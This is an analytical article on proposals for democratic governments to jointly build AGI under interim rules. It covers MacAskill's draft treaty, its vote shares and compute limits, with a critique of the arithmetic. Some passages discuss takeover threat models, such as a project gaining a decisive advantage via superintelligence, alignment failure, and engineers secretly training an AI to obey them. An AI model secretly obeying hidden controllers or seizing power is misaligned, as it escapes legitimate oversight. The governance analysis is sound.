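# A Coalition of Democratic Governments as the Developer of AGI, under Interim Rules

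## What is being proposed, and where the idea came from

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that could do all the work that people do. No such system exists yet. Whoever controls the first one may gain a great deal of power over everyone else, and researchers who take that possibility seriously disagree about who should control it.

Under this proposal, several democratic governments would build the first AGI together. They would found a joint organisation by a temporary treaty, fund it and divide the votes among themselves. Members would run the project under interim rules and bind themselves from the start to negotiate lasting ones some years later. The coalition is meant to prevent any single leader or company from controlling the technology. The rules would be interim because nobody today knows how to govern AGI permanently, and people may be better placed to work it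 out once AGI can help them. There is no existing AGI project that several democratic governments sponsor and meaningfully oversee, so the case for one rests on arguments, draft texts and comparisons with older organisations.

### The basic terms

The philosopher William MacAskill gives the most detailed version of the proposal in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of very capable AI. MacAskill defines AGI as an AI system, or a collection of them, that can do essentially every economically useful task a human can, more cheaply than the relevant humans, however expert they are. He notes that many people use a much less demanding definition.

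Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) set a lower bar for AGI than the 2026 definition. It required AGI only to match the most capable humans at essentially all economically relevant *cognitive* tasks, regardless of cost. A system that could outdo any lawyer or chip designer but could not install a kitchen would meet the 2025 definition but not the 2026 one. The same is true of a system that matched the experts at twice their price. The difference matters because, in MacAskill's draft treaty, the deadline for replacing the interim rules depends partly on when AGI arrives. He would leave a doubtful case to an expert committee.

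Superintelligence means AI far more capable than any human or human organisation across nearly all fields. An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI speeds up AI research so much that capabilities grow very fast. For example, MacAskill imagines algorithms becoming a hundred thousand times more efficient within a year, and an economy doubling in size in a year.

How much it matters who builds AGI first depends largely on whether an intelligence explosion follows. If it does, the step from AGI to superintelligence could be short, and the first project could gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead in technology and power large enough to dominate the rest of the world. If progress runs into bottlenecks instead, competitors catch up and being first matters much less. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes an intelligence explosion as fairly likely, but adds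 that nobody yet knows how fast, sustained or concentrated it would be.

In practice, controlling an AI system means controlling concrete things such as compute, the computing power needed to train a model and then run it. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, point out that the cost of running a model rises with the number of users, but the cost of training it does not. A developer has to pay the full training cost upfront whether the model will serve one country or twenty, which is the basic economic reason for governments to pool their resources. Compute can also be inspected, because the chips sit in data centres. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, therefore proposed using control of compute to enforce a worldwide ban on unauthorised training, though they conceded that better algorithms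 could eventually make compute a poor guide to how capable a model is.

A finished model consists of its weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone with a copy of them and enough compute can run the model. A joint project therefore has to protect the weights from outside thieves and from any member that might seize them for itself.

The model specification, which some developers call a constitution, states how an AI system should behave and whose instructions it should follow. Forethought expects that by default a project's governing board would have final authority to change this document and to settle cases where it is unclear. If the AI follows its specification, which nobody can take for granted, a vote on that board gives its holder a share in deciding what the most capable AI in the world will do.

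### Who might build it

MacAskill weighs an international project against three alternatives: a project of the United States government alone, private companies under regulation, and a worldwide project under the United Nations. Each alternative has at least tentative supporters. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) describes a version of the company route in which one or more corporations, with shareholders all over the world, would develop AGI within a government framework. He calls this "basically the status quo" and says he is not putting it forward with great conviction. Supporters of public ownership by one government include the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026), who called for it at the end of October in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*.

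MacAskill's list leaves out the option of nobody building AGI for now. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft agreement for that option, and describes risks that might justify slowing or stopping AI progress for decades. Some plans do not fit any single category. In AI 2040's *Plan A*, Thomas Larsen and five co-authors imagine a world that puts off superintelligence until 2040, makes all AI research public and lets dozens of companies catch up with the leaders in the meantime.

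Company-led and government-led development also overlap. MacAskill's organisation would hire one or more companies to do the work instead of employing a large engineering staff of its own, and he gives Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as examples. Forethought suspects that the government concerned would eventually step in to a private AGI project, hurriedly and without partners. If so, much of the dispute is about when governments take charge, and which ones do.

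### How the idea developed

The current run of proposals dates from 2023. That July, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) sketched four bodies that governments might want in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*. One was a Frontier AI Collaborative, an international public-private partnership that would develop cutting-edge AI and distribute it, particularly to benefit underserved societies. The proposal had little to do with who would hold power over AGI. Ho and colleagues rated joint development only a "maybe" for spreading useful technology, for safety and for managing geopolitical risk.

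Three months later, Hausenloy and colleagues went much further. Their consortium would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI, and its members would enforce a moratorium on everyone else. They explicitly did not address whether this was politically feasible. A companion paper, *Taking control* (2023), paired the consortium with a global cap on compute. Miotti, one of those colleagues, now campaigns for a ban. In September, his *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026) urged governments to act before another warning shot.

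Forethought's Intelsat report of 13 March 2025 tried to explain why the United States, with its large lead, would join a project of this sort. Earlier writers had mostly looked to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, or to CERN, the European laboratory for particle physics. Forethought expected AGI to serve mainly commercial purposes, so it turned to Intelsat, the organisation that the United States and its allies set up in 1964 to own and manage a worldwide system of communications satellites. The United States held most of the votes but needed some allied support for important decisions. The founding agreements were interim, and Washington got favourable terms quickly in return for a commitment to renegotiate them later. MacAskill adopted both features in his own design.

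In November 2025 another group, Abecassis and colleagues, proposed a coalition that leaves out the United States. Their blueprint has 29 authors, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who also worked on the 2023 paper with Ho. They address "AI bridge powers", their term for mid-sized economies outside the United States and China (other writers say middle powers), and argue that these countries could build competitive models if they pooled their resources. In 2023 Ho and colleagues worried about societies without access to advanced AI, whereas the blueprint is mostly about fairly rich countries that fear depending on someone else's AI.

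Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) gives the fullest treatment of a coalition of democracies developing AGI under interim rules. The series launched on 26 January with seven pieces, including the 2025 Intelsat report. It centres on MacAskill's design, "Intelsat for AGI", which is based on the idea that an international project can deliver most of its benefits if other countries have real influence over a fairly small number of decisions while the United States runs the project day to day. *AGI and World Government* argues for limiting the coalition to democracies and for making its rules interim.

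Two further notes in the series discuss how governments might restrain AI without stopping it. One recommends that an international project limit only the most dangerous capabilities, above all the ability to automate AI research, and promote helpful ones such as forecasting. The other proposes that once AI crosses certain thresholds, the United States would pause frontier development for a month and invite other countries to a convention to draft treaties. The last two pieces are background on voting in international organisations and the making of the UN Charter.

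### How firmly the authors hold it

MacAskill says that his note is closer to work in progress than to Forethought's usual publications, and that he does not currently plan to pursue this line of research further. He writes that he made the draft treaty concrete "at the cost of being almost certainly off-base in the specifics". He tentatively thinks an international project is the most desirable of the feasible options, but he hesitates because such a regime would be so unusual, might be bureaucratic and make bad decisions, and might concentrate power more than well-regulated private development would. He is more confident that it is worth having a good design ready in case some event suddenly changes the political mood. The Intelsat report does not claim that a multilateral project is the right approach at all.

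*AGI and World Government* considers a scenario in which the first AGI project grows into a de facto world government, and examines which features of the project would look better in that light. It describes its answers as weakly held. It argues that the scenario makes those features more desirable than they would otherwise be, but does not try to settle whether they are desirable all things considered. A reader who finds the scenario far-fetched could therefore accept every step of the note and still prefer private companies.

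### Developers and governments in late 2026

Private companies, mostly American, build the most capable AI today. Frontier development, meaning work on the most advanced models, happens mainly in two countries, according to *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, a summary of the bridge-powers blueprint. Abecassis and colleagues put the American share of the world's AI compute in 2025 at about 75%, China's at 15% and the European Union's at 5%. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* cites an estimate of nearly $286 billion for private AI investment in the United States in 2025, against a reported $12.4 billion in China, though the Chinese figure leaves out much state-directed funding. Five American firms expect to make capital investments of more than $700 billion in 2026, a large part of it for AI.

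The US government oversees these companies mainly through promises they have made. At the end of September, President Trump and six firms signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). After a White House meeting on 3 December, the administration said that the companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to form internal teams and hire external auditors by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will aim to have board committees review their compliance by the same date. Audits by firms that the companies themselves hire fall short of the "meaningful" government oversight in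 MacAskill's definition.

The administration has also created a "Super Intelligence Force", led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, whose tasks include reaching out to AI companies, consumers and religious organisations, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). "Super intelligence" here is the president's preferred name for AI in general and has little to do with the technical term. In November the Justice Department launched a task force with a similar name. Judging by Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), it targets foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters who might compromise American AI, so it protects the developers at least as much as it supervises them.

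OpenAI, a leading developer, says in *People must remain in control of the future* that it makes consequential safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories work to comparable standards. It wants shared standards and limits on how far superintelligence may surpass people, in a market where many companies compete. Some members of Congress want to go much further. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* quotes Representative Yassamin Ansari, who called in November for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

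Other governments have begun to act together, so far mostly through declarations. On 9 November the Prime Minister of Canada published the *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), a French-led initiative. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* lists six governments (Canada, Bahrain, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* also lists Japan. The companies promise to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut systems down when things go wrong. The declaration is not binding, and the United States, China, Google and Meta have not signed it. Since Bahrain is a signatory, the group is not limited to democracies.

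Cooperation in Europe is more practical, though modest in scale. Mediafax's *Macron adună opt giganți industriali europeni într-o alianță pentru inteligența artificială* reports that eight companies, including Airbus, the chip-equipment maker ASML and the AI developer Mistral, agreed in December to work together on AI under an initiative of Emmanuel Macron and the Dutch politician Rob Jetten. Canada had joined Europe's shared supercomputing network in October, a day after taking a stake in the Canadian AI company Cohere. According to BetaKit's *Canada to join European supercomputer program, collaborate on tech priorities*, Canadian researchers and businesses can now apply for time on JUPITER, a powerful machine in Germany, and Canada is open to adding its own planned supercomputer to the network. These democracies share public computing power but have no common AGI project to use it.

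## The case for a coalition of democracies rather than one developer

The main argument for a joint project starts from the power that the first AGI might give whoever controls it. In *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, MacAskill and Hadshar (2026) argue that the project that builds AGI could become a world government without anyone intending it. If there is a real chance of that, the founders should ask how they would want a world government to work, as well as how to run a laboratory.

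### From a governing board to a world government

Suppose researchers can solve alignment, the problem of getting an AI to pursue the aims its developers intend. If the project's governing board has the last word on the model specification, the board then controls the first AGI and, by default, the project's later systems.

If a large intelligence explosion then followed, the project would soon have superintelligence while others were still trying to reach AGI. MacAskill and Hadshar think it might then be able to automate more than 99% of the economy, build an army very quickly, disarm other military powers without bloodshed, prevent anyone else from developing superintelligence and take control of resources in space. They admit this is speculative. But if even some of it is right, the project would have a decisive strategic advantage unless others checked it quickly.

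At that point the project decides what happens to everybody else. It could give power back, for instance by publishing the model weights or handing them to political leaders, but nobody outside could make it do so. It would be a "de facto world government" only in the sense that other countries could not overrule it, even if no treaty gave it authority over them.

### Where the argument could fail

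If alignment fails, the board's votes have little effect and the main danger is the AI itself. The board might also not have final control over the AI. For example, an independent court might have to approve changes to the specification, or engineers might secretly train the AI to obey them instead of the board.

The step from AGI to a decisive advantage is the most doubtful one, and it depends on the speed, scale and concentration of progress. The faster capabilities grow, the less time rivals have to respond. Scale depends on how long the rapid growth lasts, since a burst that ends after a few months might let competitors catch up. Concentration is how well the project can manage without outsiders. If it needs a steady supply of new chips from abroad, the countries that make them can bargain for a share of control. MacAskill and Hadshar say the evidence cannot rule out an explosion that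 is very fast, very sustained and very concentrated. That is a much weaker claim than saying one is likely, and their scenario needs a good deal of all three at once.

Other governments could also intervene before the advantage became decisive, by threatening war or withholding chipmaking equipment until they got access to the weights. And a project that could dominate the world might not do so. A coalition might find it especially hard to agree to dominate others if its members can block one another.

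The odds that an AGI developer ends up as a world government also depend on who the developer is. A private company is the least likely to, because its own government has far more force, can monitor the company and can take it over. No authority has that power over a national government, so only other countries can check it. A coalition would weaken that check, because it would have more military power than any one member, might include the whole semiconductor supply chain, and would leave fewer potential adversaries outside.

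So by MacAskill and Hadshar's own account, a coalition makes the feared scenario more likely, though they hope it also makes that scenario much less bad. They are betting that the checks inside the coalition will be worth more than the outside checks it removes, and most of the case for a coalition depends on their being right.

### Governments rather than companies

Company boards exist to oversee businesses, and MacAskill and Hadshar object that nobody has designed or tested corporate governance as a way to control political power. By default, a company's AGI would follow either the chief executive or the company's formal decision procedures. If it follows the chief executive, that person is close to being an autocrat. If it follows the procedures, the chief executive might still outwit the board, collude with it or start ignoring it once the AGI exists. Even if the procedures held, the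 largest shareholders would have control, and they are probably a small fraction of society. Democratic governments have far more legitimacy, and democracy is the best way of handling political power that people have tried.

I would put less weight on the track record than they do.

Replying to MacAskill and Hadshar, a commenter called damc4 pointed out that elected officials have never before had the chance to seize so much power so quickly. Past presidents with autocratic ambitions needed soldiers, police and civil servants to cooperate, and AGI might remove that need. Democratic institutions would also be untested in this situation, though they would still answer to far more people than a company that answers to its shareholders. MacAskill and Hadshar also concede that government control could concentrate power further, since governments face fewer checks than companies, or could raise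 the risk of AI takeover if governments handle safety less competently.

They also argue that the state would take over a private AGI project sooner or later, so the choice is between a planned government project and an improvised one. Their only evidence for this political prediction is the size of the stakes. If the prediction is right, it is a good reason to have a plan ready, but a weaker reason to take AGI away from companies now, because a government that intervenes late could still follow a plan that diplomats had drawn up early.

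### Several governments rather than one

MacAskill and Hadshar offer a deliberately simple calculation. They assume a 20% chance that the leader of a democracy has authoritarian impulses. If one leader controls the project, there is a 20% chance of an attempt to make it autocratic. If four leaders would have to cooperate in the attempt, the chance falls to 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.16%.

Multiplying in this way assumes that leaders turn authoritarian independently, which seems optimistic. Ebenezer Dukakis, another reader who replied to the note, observed that people often agree more with like-minded foreigners than with their opponents at home, so the same political movement could win power in several member countries at once. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance of an international authoritarian wave that raises each leader's probability to 60%, and that the probability is otherwise about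 16%, which keeps the average at 20%. The chance that all four leaders want autocracy is then about 1.3%, roughly eight times the original figure. That is still far below 20%, so the argument holds even with a fair amount of correlation.

The argument for a coalition depends much more on the assumption that its leaders would have to cooperate to seize power. Among four leaders, the chance that at least one has authoritarian impulses is 59%. If any single member could seize the data centres and the weights, adding members would increase the risk. The benefit of a coalition depends on whether its members could restrain one another, and this cannot be determined by calculations about leaders' characters.

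In Forethought's note on the design of an international project, MacAskill argues that few leaders of democracies want to be autocrats, so the median leader of a group is much less likely to want this than a leader picked at random. Using the same 20% figure, at least five out of nine leaders would have authoritarian impulses in only about 2% of cases. But the median leader prevails only where votes are roughly equal. MacAskill's draft gives the United States 52% of the votes and lets a simple majority settle most matters, so the United States can decide those matters alone. The median argument applies only to the few major decisions that also need other members' consent.

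The specification may be a better safeguard. In Wiblin's *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think* (2026), an interview recorded in February, MacAskill says that countries drafting an AI's constitution together would each want it to refuse to help with a self-coup, in which a leader who came to office lawfully seizes unlawful powers. Canada or Japan has strong reason to insist that the AI not help an American president do this, and the United States has the same interest regarding their leaders. On this view, a coalition makes each member less likely to turn authoritarian, whereas the calculation with 20% takes that probability as given.

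Wiblin told MacAskill that critics had called the plan dystopian because the United States would lead the project and the project could have no competitors. MacAskill agreed there was "a huge tension" and called it the main worry about a multilateral project. He argued in defence that if governments do create such a project, the United States would probably have built AGI by itself otherwise. That is a fair reply to people who prefer a national project, but it does little to answer those who think regulated private development is still possible.

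Recent polling makes it harder to treat the United States as a safe exception. According to Pew Research Center's *Trump Gets Negative Reviews Internationally* (2026), a median of 23% of adults across 36 countries have confidence in President Trump's leadership of world affairs, and concern about the health of American democracy is rising. In another Pew survey, from spring 2026, 69% of Americans were dissatisfied with how their democracy was working, compared with a median of 54% in 16 high-income countries. Dissatisfaction is a poor measure of support for autocracy, since some people are dissatisfied because they fear for democracy. Good Authority's *More Republicans now support “strong leaders” who “bend the rules”* (2026) provides more direct evidence, reporting survey data in which more Republicans approve of a strong leader who bends the rules to get things done than did in 2021 or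 2023.

These figures strengthen the case for sharing control with other governments, but they also make it harder for those governments to justify joining a project in which the United States would hold most of the votes.

### Democracies rather than all states

MacAskill and Hadshar's least controversial reason for sharing control among only a handful of democracies is feasibility. A global democracy would require the United States to give up a great deal of power, and it probably would not agree. Pushing hard for one could prevent any multilateral project and leave the United States to develop AGI alone. In his design note, MacAskill adds that a UN project would involve more concessions to authoritarian countries and could stall in the Security Council. He accepts that a coalition would be less legitimate than a UN project and less likely to include China, which could lead to a race or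 a conflict.

#### Counting moral views

MacAskill and Hadshar also want those who decide the future to hold many moral views and be able to compromise, partly because a diverse group is likely to include at least some thoughtful people. In the interview with Wiblin, MacAskill says that any single ruler probably has the wrong moral outlook, even after reflection. He adds that the people who reach absolute power are far from a random sample, citing Stalin, Hitler and Mao, and that a ruler without equals gets little of the pushback that makes people reconsider their values.

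From this they argue that a coalition would capture most of the possible gain. Going from one ruler to a hundred million represented people is an increase of eight orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Going from the hundreds of millions in a coalition to all eight billion people on Earth adds only about one more.

The arithmetic is right, but it measures diversity on a logarithmic scale, so going from one person to ten counts as much as going from 800 million to eight billion. Such a scale has some merit, because a second person is quite likely to hold a view that the first does not, while a second hundred million people mostly hold views already found among the first hundred million. By headcount, however, a coalition of this kind would leave out about nine-tenths of humanity. Whole religious and philosophical traditions have most of their followers outside the rich democracies, so the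 people left out could add more new views than the logarithmic scale suggests.

The calculation also counts everyone a government represents as a decision-maker. In a coalition, a board of a few governments would vote on the model specification. Going from one ruler to nine governments increases the number of decision-makers by about one order of magnitude.

The case for a coalition could instead rest on representation. The United States represents about 340 million people, and the eight countries that MacAskill and Hadshar consider most likely to join have about 750 million between them. Moving from an American project to the coalition would slightly more than double the number of people represented, but moving from the coalition to the whole world would multiply it by about eleven. The argument from representation is therefore a stronger reason to expand from a coalition to the world than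 from one democracy to a coalition. It does support avoiding autocracy, but to favor a coalition on that ground, its defenders still need the claim that several governments are less likely than one to end up with a single ruler.

Another reason MacAskill and Hadshar expect little from global representation is that most beings with moral status are future people, animals or digital minds, and neither a coalition nor a world democracy would represent them. This is true, but a dictatorship would not represent them either, and MacAskill and Hadshar still consider the difference between a coalition and a dictatorship enormous.

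#### The survey on strong leaders

Their most controversial argument is that a global democracy might be more prone to authoritarianism. They cite a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people supposedly approved of government by a strong leader or the armed forces. They write that only 31% did in the countries most likely to join an AGI project, namely the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Australia.

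The survey appears to be one Pew conducted in early 2023. Pew Research Center's *Who likes authoritarianism, and how do they want to change their government?* (2024) does not contain the 64% figure. It does contain 31%, but as the median for all 24 countries. MacAskill and Hadshar's footnote lists only 22 countries, leaving out the United States and Australia, although they count both as likely members of the coalition.

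The figure of 64% is probably an average weighted by population. Pew weights the answers within each country to represent its adults, but does not weight countries by size. *Representative Democracy Remains a Popular Ideal* (Wike, Fetterolf and colleagues, 2024) gives separate results for strong-leader rule and military rule. Even if nobody had approved of both, a simple average of the 24 countries could not exceed about 51%. Weighting by population raises the average because 85% of Indians approved of at least one, and India has by far the largest population in the survey. The 31% for the eight likely members may also be correct, and its match to Pew's median a coincidence, since the country tables put the simple average for those eight somewhere between 24% and 36%.

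| Measure, 2023 | All 24 countries | Eight likely members |
|---|---|---|
| At least one of the two systems, according to MacAskill and Hadshar | 64% | 31% |
| At least one of the two systems, Pew's median | 31% | not published |
| Strong-leader rule alone, median | 26% | 23% (calculated from the country results) |

The right weighting depends on the alternative to the coalition. For a world body with one vote per person, an average across people would be appropriate, and India's size would matter a great deal. For one with one vote per country, the median is the better guide, and the contrast on strong-leader rule almost disappears. Some likely coalition members are above the overall median, including South Korea at 35% and the United Kingdom at 31%.

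The wording matters too, because Pew described a leader who could make decisions without interference from parliament or the courts. Respondents could also approve of as many systems as they liked. In India, 79% called representative democracy a good system as well, so most Indians must have approved of both. Majorities in all 24 countries approved of representative democracy. When Pew asked an open question about how to improve democracy, hardly anyone proposed replacing it with a nondemocratic system.

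More importantly, the survey did not cover China, Russia or any other country where elections play no real part, so it provides little evidence about the governments that a coalition of democracies would most want to exclude. Wike and colleagues found that support for strong-leader rule falls steeply as national income rises, with a correlation of −0.80. Taken at face value, this finding would support a coalition of rich countries and count against admitting democracies such as India, Indonesia and Mexico. The better argument for excluding autocracies is that their leaders already rule without the limits that the coalition is supposed to preserve.

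### A lead that leaves time to pause

A coalition could pool chips, money and researchers, and so might get further ahead of its competitors than any one member could. MacAskill values such a lead largely because it would let the project slow down. Suppose the project is a year ahead when its AI starts to automate AI research, and engineers then notice behaviour they cannot explain. They could stop for three months to investigate and still be about nine months ahead. With a two-week lead, they would have to carry on or risk losing first place. MacAskill thinks even being able to pause for a few months at a time could be hugely valuable.

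A comfortable lead would also reduce the pressure to develop dangerous military applications. The project could bring forward uses of AI that are helpful but less profitable, and ban some of the most dangerous ones. Part of this benefit comes from the members' promise to stop frontier training outside the project, which would end the race among their own companies. A single government could do the same among its own companies without allies, but the coalition would add the allies' resources and some assurance that they will not become competitors.

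MacAskill would have the project get decisively ahead by paying for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. He notes that on current trends the largest run will cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, so the project could outspend everyone else only for a limited time. He says the larger runs would bring AGI sooner, which he would gladly accept if the developers gained more control over the process, including the ability to stop and start.

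The trade is risky because the acceleration comes first and the pause may never come. More participating countries mean more places from which spies could steal the weights, and a theft could wipe out the lead overnight. Slow joint decisions could let competitors catch up. A government that believed it was close to a decisive advantage might prefer not to pause. Even a well-run project could pause only while its lead lasted, unless its rivals agreed to stop as well, and the most important rival would probably be China.

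## A draft treaty: membership, votes and what the United States would gain

A coalition could restrain its members only through rules about who belongs, who votes and what the votes decide. MacAskill wrote such rules for his design, Intelsat for AGI, in a plain-English treaty that Forethought published as an appendix to his 2026 note. The treaty and the note's main text differ in several places, and some differences affect how much power the United States would have.

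### The nine founding members

The founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The first five belong to the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that already has arrangements for sharing secrets. The other four are essential to the semiconductor supply chain. The Dutch company ASML, for example, makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits on advanced chips. MacAskill calls these countries natural founders because they have hard power over AI development. He admits that the group is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population, but defends it as feasible.

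MacAskill's draft leaves out Taiwan, although Taiwanese factories make most of the world's advanced chips. He does this to improve the chances that China will join. In a footnote to the newsletter version of his Forethought note, *An international project to develop AGI*, he suggests that Taiwan could invest as "Chinese Taipei", the name it uses in the World Trade Organization. It might get discounted shares in return for providing chip factories.

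Leaving Taiwan out would deprive the founders of the partner whose exports the United States most needs, and would remove only one of China's likely objections. China would still be buying a minority stake in an organisation that the United States dominates, and the members could vote to refuse its application. When the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on AI supply chains in November, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said that China opposed closed groupings and divisions along ideological lines, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). A founding group made up only of American allies would probably get the same response.

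Other countries and economic areas such as the European Union could join later by buying shares and accepting the rules. The only companies the treaty text invites to become members are those worth more than $1 trillion, although elsewhere it lets companies and individuals in general buy shares. Later members need not be democracies, since China is on the list of invited countries.

MacAskill also envisions campaigners in the United States persuading their government to open talks, while a few other democracies form a coalition to bargain as a group. That coalition would then make a deal with the US government, and all other countries would be invited to join afterwards.

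### Contractors, and a limit on everyone else

The organisation would own the models its contractors built, so a contractor would have no right to sell them unless the members voted to pass on the intellectual property. Development would follow a responsible scaling policy, which ties each increase in capability to stricter safeguards. Members holding two thirds of the votes would have to approve the policy.

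Member countries would contribute money, services or products in return for a share of the profits, influence over decisions and the right to buy frontier chips. MacAskill's example of a frontier chip, Nvidia's H100 "or better", already looks dated. The United States now licenses sales to China of the H200, a later chip in Nvidia's second tier, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The treaty text implies that only members could buy frontier chips, which would require Washington to tighten its current export policy.

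Under the treaty's main obligation, members could train a model with more than 10^27 FLOP (floating-point operations, the individual calculations a computer performs) only if the organisation approved and its inspectors could verify that the model was not gaining the ability to meaningfully automate AI research and development.

Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation an IAEA for AI an NPT for AI*, gives 10^26 FLOP as the size of the largest training runs when he was writing, so MacAskill's limit of 10^27 FLOP is ten times higher. Developers seldom publish how much compute they use, so it is hard to say which models of late 2026 exceed the limit. If the largest runs grow four- or fivefold a year, about the pace of recent years, they take around a year and a half to grow tenfold. On that trend, the leading developers have probably reached the limit by now or are close to it. The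 treaty would then restrict their next models from the day it took effect, while most other AI developers would be unaffected.

MacAskill expects the right threshold to change as algorithms improve, and he lets the organisation adjust it. But his list of major decisions that need a supermajority includes neither the threshold nor permission for individual training runs. The United States, with a majority of the votes, could apparently raise the limit or approve its own companies' runs without any ally's agreement.

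### Restricting AI that does AI research

The treaty's condition about automating research reflects an argument in Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*. The note would restrict much less than most proposals for an international project, which would bring all frontier AI under the project's control, including systems that might help people cope with AI's dangers.

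The main concern is the automation of AI research, including chip design, because that could set off an intelligence explosion. The project would therefore have a monopoly only on training runs that are both above the compute threshold and aimed at automating AI research or producing other potentially catastrophic technologies, such as engineered pathogens.

Governments could enforce this through permits, as the draft treaty does. To get one, a trusted company would accept oversight and promise not to improve the automation of AI research. Governments could instead require no permit and make it illegal to train such a system above the threshold. That would be less restrictive than permits but riskier, because nobody would check in advance.

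Very large training runs are so expensive that only a handful of companies would need watching. Inspectors could test a model's capabilities regularly during training, or work inside the company. Executives who broke the rules could go to jail, and their companies could lose the right to train further models. Companies that complied could still make large profits from other kinds of AI. Forethought concludes that the rule looks enforceable even without a precise definition of the banned capability, and compares it with laws against financial fraud, which also cannot specify every case in advance.

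A reader of the note asked how anyone would draw a bright line around AI that can meaningfully do AI research. The comparison with fraud only partly answers this. Courts can rely on a long history of fraud cases and on evidence of what the accused intended, but a model may acquire a skill that nobody intended to give it. Much of AI research is also programming, which is one of the main things customers pay AI companies for, so a strict rule would take away a valuable product. If the rule were lenient, it might permit a model that outsiders could fine-tune, meaning train a little further, until it had the prohibited capability, a danger the note lists.

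The note also recommends encouraging helpful capabilities, such as forecasting, policy analysis, reasoning about ethical problems, finding agreements that benefit all sides, and teaching decision-makers quickly. Governments could fund them with grants and prizes, promise in advance to buy systems that meet a given standard, or have the international project build them. Ideally, AI would become superhuman in these narrow areas, as it already is at chess, before anyone built more general or more dangerous systems.

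Some of these tools would be worth giving to rivals. If the United States and China both had AI that was good at finding mutually beneficial treaties, each would gain from the other having it. Countries outside the project would also have less reason to race if they were getting richer from AI they could legally use. Foreign governments and the industry would therefore be more likely to accept a narrow ban than a total one. The drawback of a narrow ban is that inspectors would have to judge what each large model can do, whereas a total ban would require them only to detect large training runs.

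### Counting the votes

Votes would depend on shares in the organisation. The United States would hold 52% of the shares, and the other eight founders would hold 15% between them. Another 10% would be reserved for countries in good standing, meaning those that keep to the training limits and do not attack any member. The remaining 23% would be for sale in stages to later members, including companies, but companies would get no votes.

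Ordinary decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could always decide them alone. Major decisions need two thirds of the votes. The United States would hold 52% of the shares. MacAskill's main text also gives it 52% of the votes, which is well short of two thirds, but that is correct only if every share carries a vote, and shares owned by companies do not. MacAskill does not work through the other cases, so the percentages below are calculated from his equity shares, depending on which of them vote.

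| Shares that carry votes | US share of votes | What the US still needs for two thirds |
|---|---|---|
| All shares | 52.0% | 14.7 points |
| All except the 10% reserved for countries in good standing | 57.8% | 8.9 points |
| All except the 23% for sale | 67.5% | nothing |
| Only the founders' shares | 77.6% | nothing |

If all shares vote, the United States and the other eight founders together have 67%, just above two thirds. If one average-sized founder dropped out, the rest would have about 65% and would need votes from later members. The United States could also win a vote without the other founders. Their 15% is far too small to block a decision, and the United States would have 85% if all the later members voted with it.

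If companies bought the 23%, only 77 of every 100 shares would carry votes. The American 52 would then be 67.5% of the voting shares, enough to pass major decisions alone. Most companies worth more than $1 trillion are American, and a US government that wanted full control could encourage them to invest, since foreign governments could not vote with the shares those companies bought.

The same thing happens at the start, before anyone has bought the shares for sale. In this period the members would choose a contractor and settle the basic constraints on the AI's behaviour, so these votes would be among the most important the organisation ever held.

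It is also unclear whether the 10% of equity reserved for countries in good standing would carry votes. MacAskill says that countries vote according to equity, but he lists influence over decisions as an extra benefit of membership. If the reserved shares carry no votes, companies would need to buy only 12 of the 23 percentage points for the United States to reach two thirds.

Another rule in the main text would actually bind the United States. It requires that two thirds of the founding members, or six of the nine, also agree to a major decision. Each country counts equally, so New Zealand would have as much weight as Japan. The United States would have to persuade five other founders, for instance its four Five Eyes partners and Germany. Any four founders could block a decision, for instance the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany.

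The draft treaty text leaves this rule out. It requires only two thirds of the vote share for major decisions, including amendments to the treaty. If governments adopted the text as written and companies bought the shares for sale, the United States could rewrite the whole agreement alone. This looks like a drafting error, but negotiations based on the text would begin without the allies' main protection.

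Fixing the American vote at 52%, however many shares the companies bought, would also help, because the United States would then always need some foreign votes for a major decision. It could still choose whichever members were easiest to win over, so founder consent would do more to protect the allies as a group.

A smaller problem is that New Zealand might not get a seat on the board of governors, which would consist of countries with more than 1% of the investment. The eight smaller founders would hold 1.9% each on average, but if they invested in proportion to the size of their economies, New Zealand would hold only about 0.2%. Its consent would still count as one of the nine.

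### Which decisions are major

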